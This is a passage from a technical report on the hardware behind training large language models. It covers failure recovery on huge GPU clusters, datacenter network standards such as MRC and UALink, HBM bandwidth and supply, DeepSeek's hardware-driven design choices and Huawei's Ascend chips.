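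Restarts can be automatic too. In MegaScale, a program on each server regularly sends a status message to a central controller. If a message reports a fault or fails to arrive, the controller pauses training, runs diagnostic tests, replaces the servers that fail them and resumes from the last checkpoint. Jiang and colleagues at ByteDance report more than 100 such recoveries in one run of several weeks. They also had to shorten the start-up, and cut the time needed to set up communication among 2,048 GPUs from 1,047 seconds with Megatron-LM to under five.

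The hardest faults produce no error message. About 0.5% of ByteDance's servers ran slowly enough to hold back the whole job, although ordinary tests of single GPUs found nothing wrong. In silent data corruption, a chip returns wrong numbers without crashing, and averaging the gradients spreads the error to every copy of the model. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of these cases. ByteDance often removes a whole group of servers when only one or two are at fault, because this idles a few good machines instead of keeping thousands waiting. With such methods, it kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful training up to 97% of the time.

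### At a hundred thousand chips

Meta did about as well on 32,000 GPUs, with 95% to 97% useful time. With the same approach on 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to ten minutes, so useful time falls to 44% even before counting repeated work. Failures increased faster than the number of GPUs. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have one every 50 minutes, assuming eight GPUs per server. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and it describes the 18 minutes as an estimate in one place and as production data in another.

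Restarts also became slower, because setting up communication took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 on 98,000. To keep one failure from stopping every chip, Meta's engineers divide the cluster into ten to twenty replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its replica goes offline while the others continue. Once repaired, the replica fetches the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which it is up to date. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this cuts the stall to three minutes and raises useful time to 80%. Their calculation rests on a single recovery experiment with 98,000 GPUs, and they tested the effect on the model's accuracy on only 256 GPUs.

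### How far the free software goes

On a few hundred chips, failures are mostly a nuisance. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, with hardware trouble almost every week. The developers kept four spare servers, swapped one in when needed and restarted from the last checkpoint. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that resubmitting interrupted jobs by hand made training with Nvidia's free NeMo framework only slightly longer. As recently as 2024, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* described developers taking turns on call because existing frameworks had no automatic recovery.

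Free software can also train a model of GPT-3's size. In ByteDance's tests, Megatron-LM on 1,024 GPUs ran fast enough to train one on 300 billion tokens in 26 days. For clusters of about ten thousand chips, published libraries and papers cover most of the design, but a newcomer still has to build its own monitoring and recovery system or hire people who have run one.

The claim that the barrier has fallen is weakest at a hundred thousand chips. Few organisations have a cluster that large to learn on, and even Meta found full-scale experiments too expensive to repeat. A newcomer can do some of the preparation without one. Meta's engineers imitated a 100,000-GPU run on ordinary processors and found that one recovery step took nine seconds. They reduced it to 0.7, and the real cluster later showed the same delay. But this method can't find faults in the code that runs on the GPUs. *SPARe* (Lee,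 Chen and colleagues, 2026) judges existing methods "largely unprepared" for runs of this size, and tests its own alternative, for up to 600,000 GPUs, only in simulation.

New kinds of training bring back the problem of recovering from failures, including at smaller scales. Reinforcement learning needs some GPUs to generate answers and others to update the model, and a recovery system has to treat the two groups differently. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) claims to present the first recovery system that covers every role.

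A later developer may never need a hundred thousand chips. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs, and Zhao and colleagues present this as evidence that smaller teams can compete by designing the model around the hardware. That is the company's account of its own work, but 2,048 GPUs is well within the range that free libraries already handled in 2021.

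## What must the datacenter network carry, and who can buy one that does?

Free libraries can plan the traffic among 2,048 GPUs, but the developer still has to buy or rent a network that can carry it. The network speed required depends on how the developer divides the model, because each form of parallelism sends different data at different times.

### What the chips send each other

In data parallelism, the chips average their gradients once per update. Take a model with 7 billion parameters and two-byte gradients, 14 gigabytes in all, with a complete copy on each of N chips. If every chip sent its gradients to every other chip, the traffic would soon become unmanageable. The usual method, ring all-reduce, arranges the chips in a ring and divides the gradients into N equal shares. Each chip passes a share to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes on the sum. After N − 1 steps,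 each chip has the complete total for one share. The totals then travel round the ring for another N − 1 steps until every chip has all of them. Each step moves 14/N gigabytes, so one chip sends:

2 × (N − 1) / N × 14 GB

That comes to 24.5 gigabytes for eight chips and almost 28 for a thousand. Engineers usually give network speeds in bits, eight to a byte, so a 400-gigabit-per-second link carries 50 gigabytes a second and takes 0.56 seconds to send 28 gigabytes. A link that carries 450 gigabytes a second takes 0.06 seconds.

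Whether half a second matters depends on how long the arithmetic takes. One update of this model takes 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with GPT-3's largest batch size, 3.2 million tokens. At the speed Meta got from its A100s, 1,024 A100s would finish in about 0.9 seconds. If they then stopped computing to average their gradients over 400-gigabit links, each update would take nearly 1.5 seconds.

The chips don't have to stop computing during the exchange. Training computes gradients from the last layer backwards, so they can exchange the last layer's gradients while still working on the earlier layers. The backward pass accounts for four of the six operations per parameter, or 0.6 seconds here, which is long enough for almost the whole exchange. But if the developer doubles the number of chips and keeps the same batch, the backward pass takes only 0.3 seconds while the exchange still takes 0.56, so the chips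 wait for at least a quarter of a second. Faster chips have the same effect, so a network that was fast enough for one generation of GPUs may be too slow for the next.

Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer among chips, sends partial results much more often. GPT-3 represents each token by 12,288 numbers, so a passage of 2,048 tokens takes up 50 megabytes, and the chips have to sum partial results of that size four times per layer. When eight chips share a layer, each sends about 350 megabytes per layer for every passage. Sending that much takes 7 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes a second and less than 1 millisecond at 450, compared with about 19 milliseconds for the arithmetic on A100s. This communication is also harder to overlap with arithmetic, because the next calculation usually needs the sum.

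In a mixture-of-experts model, the traffic to and from the experts is less predictable because its destinations depend on the text, so several chips may send to the same chip at once. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* connects the move toward these models with their need for vast bandwidth between machines.

Average speed is a poor guide to how well a network handles all this, because each round of communication lasts as long as its slowest transfer (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026). The paper, *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies and is one of the most detailed accounts of a frontier developer's network.

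### Scale-up networks

Large datacenters have separate networks for short and long distances. A scale-up network uses very fast links to join chips into a group, and a slower scale-out network joins many such groups. Developers try to keep partial results, and as much of the expert traffic as possible, inside a group.

Nvidia's scale-up link, NVLink, used to join the eight GPUs of a single server, but Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs in one group. Each GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second with the others, counting both directions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. That is twice the speed of the previous generation, Blackwell. Nine trays of switches carry the rack's 260 terabytes a second of traffic. The switches can also add up the gradients and return the total, so that each chip needs to send its 14 gigabytes only once.

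Google connects its own AI chips, called TPUs, in a different way. The training version of its latest generation, TPU 8t, uses a three-dimensional grid in which every row wraps round to its own start, so each chip has direct links to six neighbours. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, report that up to 9,600 chips can form one such group. The drawback is distance. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, data for the farthest chip has to cross half of each ring:

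8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

This is fine for a ring all-reduce, where each chip exchanges data only with its neighbours, but slow for sending tokens to distant experts. Google therefore chose a layout with more direct links for TPU 8i, which is meant mainly for running models and for reinforcement learning. It puts four chips on a board, eight boards in a group and 36 groups in a pod. That makes 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active, and no two are more than seven hops apart. Google claims up to 50% lower delay for communication-heavy work.

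### Scale-out networks

Scale-out networks for training use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network adapter writes directly into another machine's memory with little work for the processors. Developers mostly choose between InfiniBand, a specialised technology supplied mainly by Nvidia, and Ethernet, the ordinary datacenter standard, with an RDMA extension called RoCE. The table shows how long it would take to send the 28 gigabytes from the earlier example over current links at full speed.

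| Link | Speed per GPU, one direction | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 800-gigabit Ethernet, in OpenAI's clusters of Blackwell GPUs | 100 GB/s | 0.28 s |
| 1.6-terabit scale-out adapter for Vera Rubin | 200 GB/s | 0.14 s |
| NVLink, Blackwell | 900 GB/s | 0.03 s |
| NVLink, Vera Rubin | 1,800 GB/s | 0.02 s |

The links run to switches. A leading Ethernet switch handles 51.2 terabits a second, enough for 64 ports of 800 gigabits. To let every GPU send at full speed, each bottom-tier switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for the next tier of switches. Two tiers can connect 2,048 GPUs this way, and three can connect 65,536. OpenAI and Microsoft connect more GPUs by splitting each 800-gigabit adapter into several slower ports, each connected to a separate network called a plane. With eight planes, the same switch has 512 ports of 100 gigabits, and two tiers can connect 131,072 GPUs. Araujo and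 colleagues calculate that, at full speed, this design needs two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as a three-tier design. By my count, it needs 6,144 switches for 131,072 GPUs, while three tiers need 5,120 for half as many GPUs.

Congestion is the other difficulty. Conventional RoCE keeps each transfer on one path so that its packets arrive in order. As a result, two large transfers may share a link while other links are idle. OpenAI worked for two years with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia on an alternative, Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which spreads the packets of one transfer over hundreds of paths. Each packet carries its final memory address, so the order of arrival doesn't matter. When a packet is lost, the adapter stops using that path and sends test packets along it until it works again.

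In a ring all-reduce on 64 GPUs, Araujo and colleagues found that RoCE with one connection generally reached only half the possible speed. Splitting the transfer across more connections helped, but one MRC connection still did better than 16 RoCE connections. When they made the adapters drop 1% of packets, MRC fell to about a third of its intended speed and RoCE became practically unusable. MRC's designers ran these tests themselves and had no large cluster on which to compare it directly with RoCE.

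They also describe a real training job on 50,000 GPUs in which a faulty optical part repeatedly cut four links. Throughput dropped by about a quarter for a minute and then recovered. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that before MRC, losing a link between a GPU's adapter and the first switch would have ended the job. But a network that survives its own faults prevents only some interruptions, since most of those in Meta's runs began in other parts of the machine.

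### From custom engineering to open standards

OpenAI kept its GPT-3 training code private, but in May 2026 it released the MRC specification through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an organisation in which companies share datacenter designs. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sivaramu, Tootoonchian and Wang, 2026) describes how the protocol works. Adapters from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom already support it. OpenAI says shared standards help it expand across a broader range of partners. A company that buys equipment on this scale benefits when several suppliers make compatible parts, even if its competitors can buy them too.

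Other large developers have published parts of their designs. Araujo and colleagues cite a network from the Chinese company Alibaba that connects up to 15,000 GPUs with two tiers of switches. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) describes the optical parts Meta uses between servers and switches. Google developed its own multipath protocol, Falcon, and IT-Online reports that future Nvidia adapters will support it. MRC borrows several features from Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard that replaces RoCE with an entirely new protocol. OpenAI and its partners made a smaller change to RoCE so that software could keep using much of the existing interface.

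Open standards have been harder to establish for scale-up networks. In May 2024 eight companies, including AMD, Google, Meta and Microsoft, started UALink as an alternative to NVLink. Its first specification, published in April 2025, allowed groups of up to 1,024 accelerators but required special switches. Marvell, an American chip company, planned to supply these switches and acquired XConn in January 2026 partly for that purpose (RCR Wireless, *Marvell expands AI interconnect portfolio with $540m XConn deal*, 2026).

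By then many of UALink's founders were also supporting a competing project, Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), which OCP launched in October 2025. ESUN adapts Ethernet to the short, frequent messages inside a group. Converge Digest's *OCP Releases ESUN 1.0 Spec for Ethernet-Based Scale-Up AI Fabrics* explains that ESUN replaces the usual internet address header, which takes 20 to 40 bytes, with a four-byte one. For a 256-byte message, that would cut the header's share of the total from as much as 14% to under 2%. Meta and Microsoft led the work on the specification, and more than 175 companies have joined, including Nvidia and OpenAI.

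In December 2026 Marvell stopped developing native UALink switches. Tom's Hardware's *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026) quotes Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, as seeing no remaining market for them, because the company's leading customers had chosen Ethernet. Marvell will still support the UALink protocol over Ethernet switches. Astera Labs is now the only prominent independent company expected to build native UALink switches. A small buyer can do little with a published specification if nobody makes the parts, and here a few very large customers decided which parts would be made.

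Nvidia has opened a different layer, the rack, by contributing designs for the Vera Rubin rack and compute trays to OCP in October 2026. The specification covers liquid cooling, power connections and the mechanical layout of racks that draw up to 250 kilowatts. In *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026), Nvidia's Joe DeLaere said the industry's real bottleneck was how fast it could manufacture and deploy such systems. Other manufacturers can now build compatible racks, but they still have to buy the GPUs and NVLink switches from Nvidia.

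A newcomer may get more from the software that Nvidia released at the same event. One program configures network switches automatically, and another runs realistic workloads on a new cluster to find faulty hardware before training starts. Nvidia developed both from its experience running its own cloud service. They could save a small operator some of the work that ByteDance and Meta had to do themselves.

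Copper cables limit how far a scale-up group can extend because fast electrical signals fade within a short distance. AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI formed a consortium in March 2026 to write an open standard for optical links within scale-up groups, according to The CODEW's *Networking Watch* (2026), a small technology newsletter. In August their engineers were still reporting progress on it.

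### When one site is too small

The power, cooling and space at a single site now limit the largest clusters, and better switches can't remove that limit. Nvidia's specifications put 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt datacenter. At that ratio, 100,000 would need 250 megawatts, and few sites can supply that much power and cooling. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) write in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* that training already demands more power and space than a single datacenter has. Google's new network can join 134,000 TPUs in one datacenter, and Google Cloud says that it can combine more than a million across several sites. Gupta and Mugazambi make the same claim, but they don't name a model that Google has trained this way.

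Distance affects some kinds of traffic much more than others. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If a developer split GPT-3's layers between two sites that far apart, the four exchanges per layer would add at least 20 milliseconds to the 19 milliseconds of arithmetic. The delay matters less for gradients, because the sites exchange them only once per update, and an update takes a second or more.

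The amount of data can still be a problem. Suppose each site adds up its own gradients for a model with a trillion parameters, then sends the two-terabyte total to the other site. Cisco (2025) sells a router for linking sites like these, with a capacity of 51.2 terabits a second. If half of that faced the other site and the operator had enough fibre to match, the transfer would take about 0.6 seconds. Real links would be slower. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* lists congestion, packet loss and the overhead of keeping sites synchronised among the reasons two linked clusters don't behave like one.

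### Who can buy what

| Part | Where a developer can get it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink racks | Nvidia's partners, or cloud companies | Nvidia supplies the GPUs and switches |
| TPUs and their links | Google Cloud | Google designs the whole system |
| Ethernet with remote memory access | Several makers of adapters and switches | Needs staff who can tune it |
| MRC | Free specification, with support in some recent adapters | Designed for very large clusters |
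| Ethernet scale-up switches | Announced by Arista and Marvell | Marvell expects its first revenue in 2027 at the earliest |
| Routers between datacenters | Cisco and others | Useful only to owners of several large sites |

A later developer can rent most of this without designing any of it. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture* lists CoreWeave among the early buyers of Vera Rubin, and Lambda, a smaller cloud company, advertises the same rack. Arista plans a similar Ethernet system for other makers' chips, which ServerNews reports will connect 144 accelerators in a rack and up to 1,024 across several racks.

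There is less evidence that open standards have made networks cheaper for smaller buyers. OpenAI says its design lowers the total cost of a network, and Tom's Hardware expects Ethernet to make scale-up networks cheaper than native UALink would have, but neither gives a price. The number of switches saved also depends on the size of the cluster. A cluster of 2,048 GPUs needs 96 switches with either one plane or eight, because two tiers are enough in both cases. Some smaller clusters could use fewer switches. With eight planes, 512 GPUs would need eight switches in one tier instead of 24 in two. But most of the published benefits are for clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, and a developer that rents its chips gains only if the cloud company lowers its prices.

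So far, the companies that wrote the standards have seen the clearest savings. Smaller developers can do without much of the newest equipment, since a cluster the size of DeepSeek's needs only an ordinary two-tier network.

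## Why is memory bandwidth a limit, and what hardware was built for large models?

Even if the network adds no delay, a chip can have to wait for data from its own memory. Leading AI chips keep a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor in the same package. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the processor can read from or write to this memory.

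### Operations per byte

Whether a chip spends its time calculating or waiting depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it requires for each byte that the chip moves. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on two-byte numbers and read 3.35 terabytes a second. Its break-even point is therefore:

989 trillion / 3.35 trillion ≈ 295 operations per byte

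If a task needs fewer operations per byte than this, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time, and making them faster wouldn't speed up the task.

Writing text for a single user falls far below 295 operations per byte. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read all the parameters again for every token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits (one byte) each takes up 70 gigabytes, which just fits into the H100's 80. Reading it takes 21 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 48 tokens a second. The chip does only two operations for each byte it reads, so it uses less than 1% of its arithmetic speed.

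The usual remedy is to serve many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's next token, so 148 users would raise the intensity to about 295. But each user also takes up memory. In the attention step, the model compares the new token with every earlier one, using two sets of numbers for each token, called its keys and values. The software stores these in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In DeepSeek's paper on the hardware behind DeepSeek-V3, Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5 72B, an Alibaba model of about this size, needs 328 kilobytes of cache per token. Stored at 8 bits per parameter, that model would leave about 8 gigabytes free on an H100, enough for 24,000 tokens, or a dozen users with 2,000 each. Developers therefore spread such a model over several chips, even when one could hold its parameters.

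Memory bandwidth limits pretraining less, because the model processes all the tokens of a passage at once and each reading of a parameter serves thousands of them. In reinforcement learning, however, the model has to write the answers it will learn from, so memory bandwidth limits training as well as serving customers. On a single H100, the 70-billion-parameter model would need three and a half minutes to write one answer of 10,000 tokens. Learning from that answer would take 6 × 70 billion × 10,000 operations, or about four seconds at the chip's full speed. Generating many answers together narrows the gap, but Zhao and colleagues still call generation speed a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

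### What chip makers changed

The table shows how Nvidia's main datacenter chips have developed. The figures for Rubin come from the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and the rest come from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Year | Fastest arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Largest memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125, in 16 bits | 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s |
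| A100 | 2020 | 312, in 16 bits | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,979, in 8 bits | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| B200 | 2024 | 9,000, in 4 bits | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin | 2026 | 35,000, in 4 bits | 288 GB | Up to 22 TB/s |

The V100 introduced matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and each later generation has made them faster. From the V100 to Rubin, arithmetic speed rose 280-fold, memory bandwidth 24-fold and memory capacity only ninefold.

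Smaller number formats make up for part of the difference. Halving the bits in each number halves the memory it takes up and doubles how many numbers the chip can read per second. In 16 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model would take up 140 gigabytes, too much for one H100. In 4 bits it takes up 35 gigabytes, and the ceiling for a single user rises to 96 tokens per second, from 48 in 8 bits. Even so, a V100 has to perform about 280 operations on each 16-bit number it reads to use its full computing speed, while a Rubin has to perform about 800 on each 4-bit number.

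Small formats are less precise. Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, and four bits only 16. If a single scaling factor covers a whole matrix, a few very large values can force most of the others to round to zero. The software therefore divides the matrix into small blocks and gives each its own scaling factor, so that an extreme value reduces precision only within its own block.

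Frontier developers trained the first very large models on chips that Nvidia and Google had designed for other work. Brian, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as arguing that neither Nvidia's A100 nor Google's TPUv4 could have been designed for large language models. Nvidia then built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100, along with a Transformer Engine, named after the architecture these models use. The next generation, Blackwell (which includes the B200), added 4-bit arithmetic and handles block scaling in the matrix units themselves. By then, developers of large models were Nvidia's most important customers, and anyone who buys or rents a current chip gets the features Nvidia added for them.

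NVIDIA claims that a rack of its Blackwell chips performs 30 times as well per watt as the H200, an H100 with more memory, when both run DeepSeek's V4-Pro at similar speeds for each user. This comparison includes the effect of the rack's faster links. Owners also benefit from software that others write later. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that free software raised the B200's output on V4-Pro from 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt to nearly 500,000 in six weeks, on the same hardware.

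Specialisation also makes older chips less useful. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a model with many 4-bit parameters on AMD's MI250, which has no 4-bit matrix units. The software must unpack those parameters into a larger format as it runs, which is one of the main things slowing it down. A developer with a cheap supply of old chips may therefore get less from new open-weight models than the chips' bandwidth suggests.

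### FlashAttention

Software can also reduce how much data a chip moves. The best-known example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022 together with the code. It deals with the table of scores that attention produces, one for every pair of tokens. GPT-3 computes 96 such tables in each layer. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, they take up:

96 × 2,048² × 2 bytes ≈ 805 MB

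Standard code wrote the scores to HBM, read them back to turn them into weights, wrote the weights to HBM, and read those back to average the values. These four transfers move 3.2 gigabytes per layer, which takes an A100 about 1.6 milliseconds. The matrix multiplications take only about 0.7 milliseconds at full speed.

FlashAttention cuts the calculation into tiles that fit in the small memory on the processor itself. An A100 has only about 20 megabytes of this memory, but can read it roughly ten times as fast as HBM. The chip computes the scores for one tile, uses them and discards them, so the full table never reaches HBM. This was hard because turning scores into weights means dividing by a total over the whole row, which the chip doesn't know until it has seen every tile. FlashAttention keeps a running total ℓ and the largest score so far, m. If a new tile raises the maximum to m′, the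 total becomes:

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

Here s runs over the scores in the new tile. The program rescales its running average of the values in the same way. After the last tile, the result matches ordinary attention except for rounding. During the backward pass, the chip recomputes the scores rather than storing them. It does more arithmetic in total but finishes sooner. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models about 1.7 times as fast as with Megatron-LM.

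Engineers have to adapt such code to each new chip. The second version of FlashAttention reached only about 35% of the H100's peak speed, while the third, written for that chip, reached up to 75%. Dao and his collaborators published both, so later developers could use them without a specialist who understood the H100's internal timing.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a later developer designing a model around the limits of its hardware. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with American export rules. The H800 did arithmetic on two-byte numbers as fast as the H100, but its NVLink connections to other chips in the same server carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

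DeepSeek first had to make the KV cache smaller. In GPT-3, each of the 96 attention heads in a layer has its own keys and values, which take up 4.7 megabytes per token across the whole model. Most later models let several heads share one set. DeepSeek instead trained a matrix that compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short vector, and caches only that. Zhao and colleagues tabulate the cache size per token, with each number stored in 16 bits. The last column shows the size for 100,000 tokens.

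| Model | Method | KV cache per token | For 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Compressed vector | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Shared keys and values | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Shared keys and values | 516 KB | 52 GB |

The model is also a mixture of experts, so it reads only a small part of its parameters for each token. An extra module predicts the token after next, and the main model checks the prediction in its next pass, so one reading of the parameters often yields two tokens. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these predictions are right, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

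DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic in 8 bits. Nvidia's software already allowed this, but Zhao and colleagues know of no earlier open large model that used it. DeepSeek gave each block of 128 × 128 parameters its own scaling factor. In tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, accuracy fell by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. DeepSeek didn't train the full model both ways because that would have cost too much. It published the code for the 8-bit multiplications.

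A third measure reduced traffic on the slower links between servers. Zhao and colleagues measured about 160 gigabytes a second between chips within a server and 40 between servers. In their example, each layer's 256 experts are spread evenly over eight servers, and each token goes to eight experts. Those eight could all be on different servers, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four. The network carries one copy of the token to each server, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips, so the worst case takes half as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company later dropped this restriction and redesigned how it divides the work among chips. The restriction suited a particular machine, and another developer with faster links between servers would have had little reason to copy it.

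These methods didn't remove the hardware's limits. Each H800 performed 432 trillion operations a second during training. That is 44% of its peak for 16-bit numbers and 22% of its peak for 8-bit numbers, although parts of the calculation stayed in higher precision. Up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip moved data instead of training the model. The matrix units also rounded too coarsely when they added up 8-bit products, and applying the scaling factors meant repeatedly moving partial results to other parts of the chip.

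Zhao and colleagues therefore ask chip makers for more precise addition, matrix units that apply the scaling factors themselves, separate circuits for communication, and memory stacked on top of the processor. They acknowledge that Nvidia's Blackwell chips already have built-in scaling. Nvidia announced Blackwell nine months before DeepSeek released the model, so it can't have added the feature in response to the paper. Other companies had probably run into the same problem. The paper still gives smaller chip makers a detailed list of what a large model needs, which they would otherwise have to learn from customers.

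DeepSeek has since compressed the cache much further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that shares cached values among layers and stores most of them in 4 bits. The part of the cache that grows with the length of the text takes up 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. That is 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. The method and the weights are public, so other developers can use them to do more with limited HBM.

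### The shortage of HBM

Compression helps developers use memory better, but they still depend on a few manufacturers to make it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, the kind of memory used to build HBM, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. A new factory costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start production. The industry association SEMI reports in *From Latency to Reaction* that HBM also uses more than three times as much silicon wafer per bit as standard DRAM. Each gigabyte of HBM therefore displaces more than three gigabytes of ordinary memory.

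Analysts expect supply to meet only about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027 (Maruccia, *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*). In July 2026, SK Hynix's chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). By October, the company had committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to long-term agreements and expected the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

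SK Hynix profits from the belief that memory will stay scarce, so its forecast deserves some caution. Its shares had lost about half their value since the middle of the year because investors feared that AI spending would slow, which would shorten the shortage. The contracts matter more for later developers than the forecast does, because customers that can commit to purchases years ahead get memory first, while a newcomer has to rent from one of them or pay the market price for the remaining supply.

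### Ascend and CANN

DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have a further reason to look for alternatives, since they can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips. Huawei makes AI chips called Ascend and a software platform for them called CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. In a comparison by Tom's Hardware, the Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second and a speed of 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Nvidia's Rubin has twice the memory, about five times the bandwidth and more than 17 times the arithmetic speed.

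Because bandwidth limits text generation, the Ascend chip is less far behind at running models than at training them. By the earlier calculation, it could generate up to 57 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model, slightly more than an H100. DeepSeek already uses Ascend 950 chips to serve V4.1-Flash to customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports about 138 tokens a second for each stream over two hours, with requests averaging 98,000 tokens. That speed is DeepSeek's own figure, and most of the input was already in the cache. At 890 bytes per token, the main cache for a request of that length takes up 87 megabytes, compared with almost 7 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3's cache.

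The evidence on training is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* cites Huawei's statement that V4-Flash was partly trained on its chips. A team that included Huawei also post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 older Ascend chips, according to a Shenzhen government post quoted by Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. Neither claim describes pretraining a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips. *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia*, from the commentator's newsletter AI Proem, warns against interpreting V4 as an example of this.

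Leaving CUDA also takes engineering time. The best-documented example is AMD, whose chips also need their own software. When Shan and colleagues tested V4-Pro on the day of its release, the free programs vLLM and SGLang ran it on Nvidia's chips without major problems. On AMD's MI355X, each user got one or two tokens a second, slower than most people read. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times as fast within 26 days, mainly by replacing generic code with kernels written for the chip. The hardware was capable of this speed from the start, but a small developer without AMD's help would have found it nearly useless at first.

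DeepSeek has done some of this work for Ascend and given it away. In September 2026 it released libraries for matrix multiplication and for communication between experts. The multiplication library uses the same programming interfaces as DeepSeek's version for Nvidia chips, so developers have less code to rewrite. DeepSeek also added Ascend support to TileLang, a language for writing kernels that works on chips from several makers. In December it published the production code that serves V4.1-Flash. Other Chinese chip makers have done similar work. TrendForce (2026) reports that Cambricon adapted its chips to V4 on the day of release and put the code on GitHub.

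AI Proem takes V4's three-month delay as a sign that DeepSeek cared more about building up Huawei's platform than about releasing the model quickly. If that is right, the choice delayed V4 by about as much time as DeepSeek says separates V4-Pro from the frontier on reasoning tasks (three to six months). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028 and consider the software mature, but they are less positive about manufacturing. Only a fraction of Huawei's processors and HBM stacks meet the intended specification, so the company sells several grades of the same chip and pairs its weaker memory with its weaker processors.

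## Which architectures and training recipes keep working as models grow?

A developer can rarely afford to test architectures and training recipes at full size, so it tries them on small models instead. The results often don't carry over to larger ones. Epoch AI's newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small tests can also miss methods that become useful only at larger scale. The newsletter argues that reinforcement learning for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2, but it became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

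*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of a problem that tests using only short lists of numbers would miss. In the attention step, the model scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, element by element and adding up the products. If the numbers are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the score for lists of length d has variance d, so its typical size is √d, which is 2 for lists of four numbers and 8 for lists of 64. The model then turns scores into weights proportional to e^score. A lead of 2 gives one token about seven times the weight of another, but a lead of 8 gives it about 3,000 times the weight. The model then attends to almost nothing else, and it learns slowly because small changes to the scores hardly affect the weights. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was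 why the method fell behind an alternative when the lists got longer, and they fixed it by dividing every score by √d.

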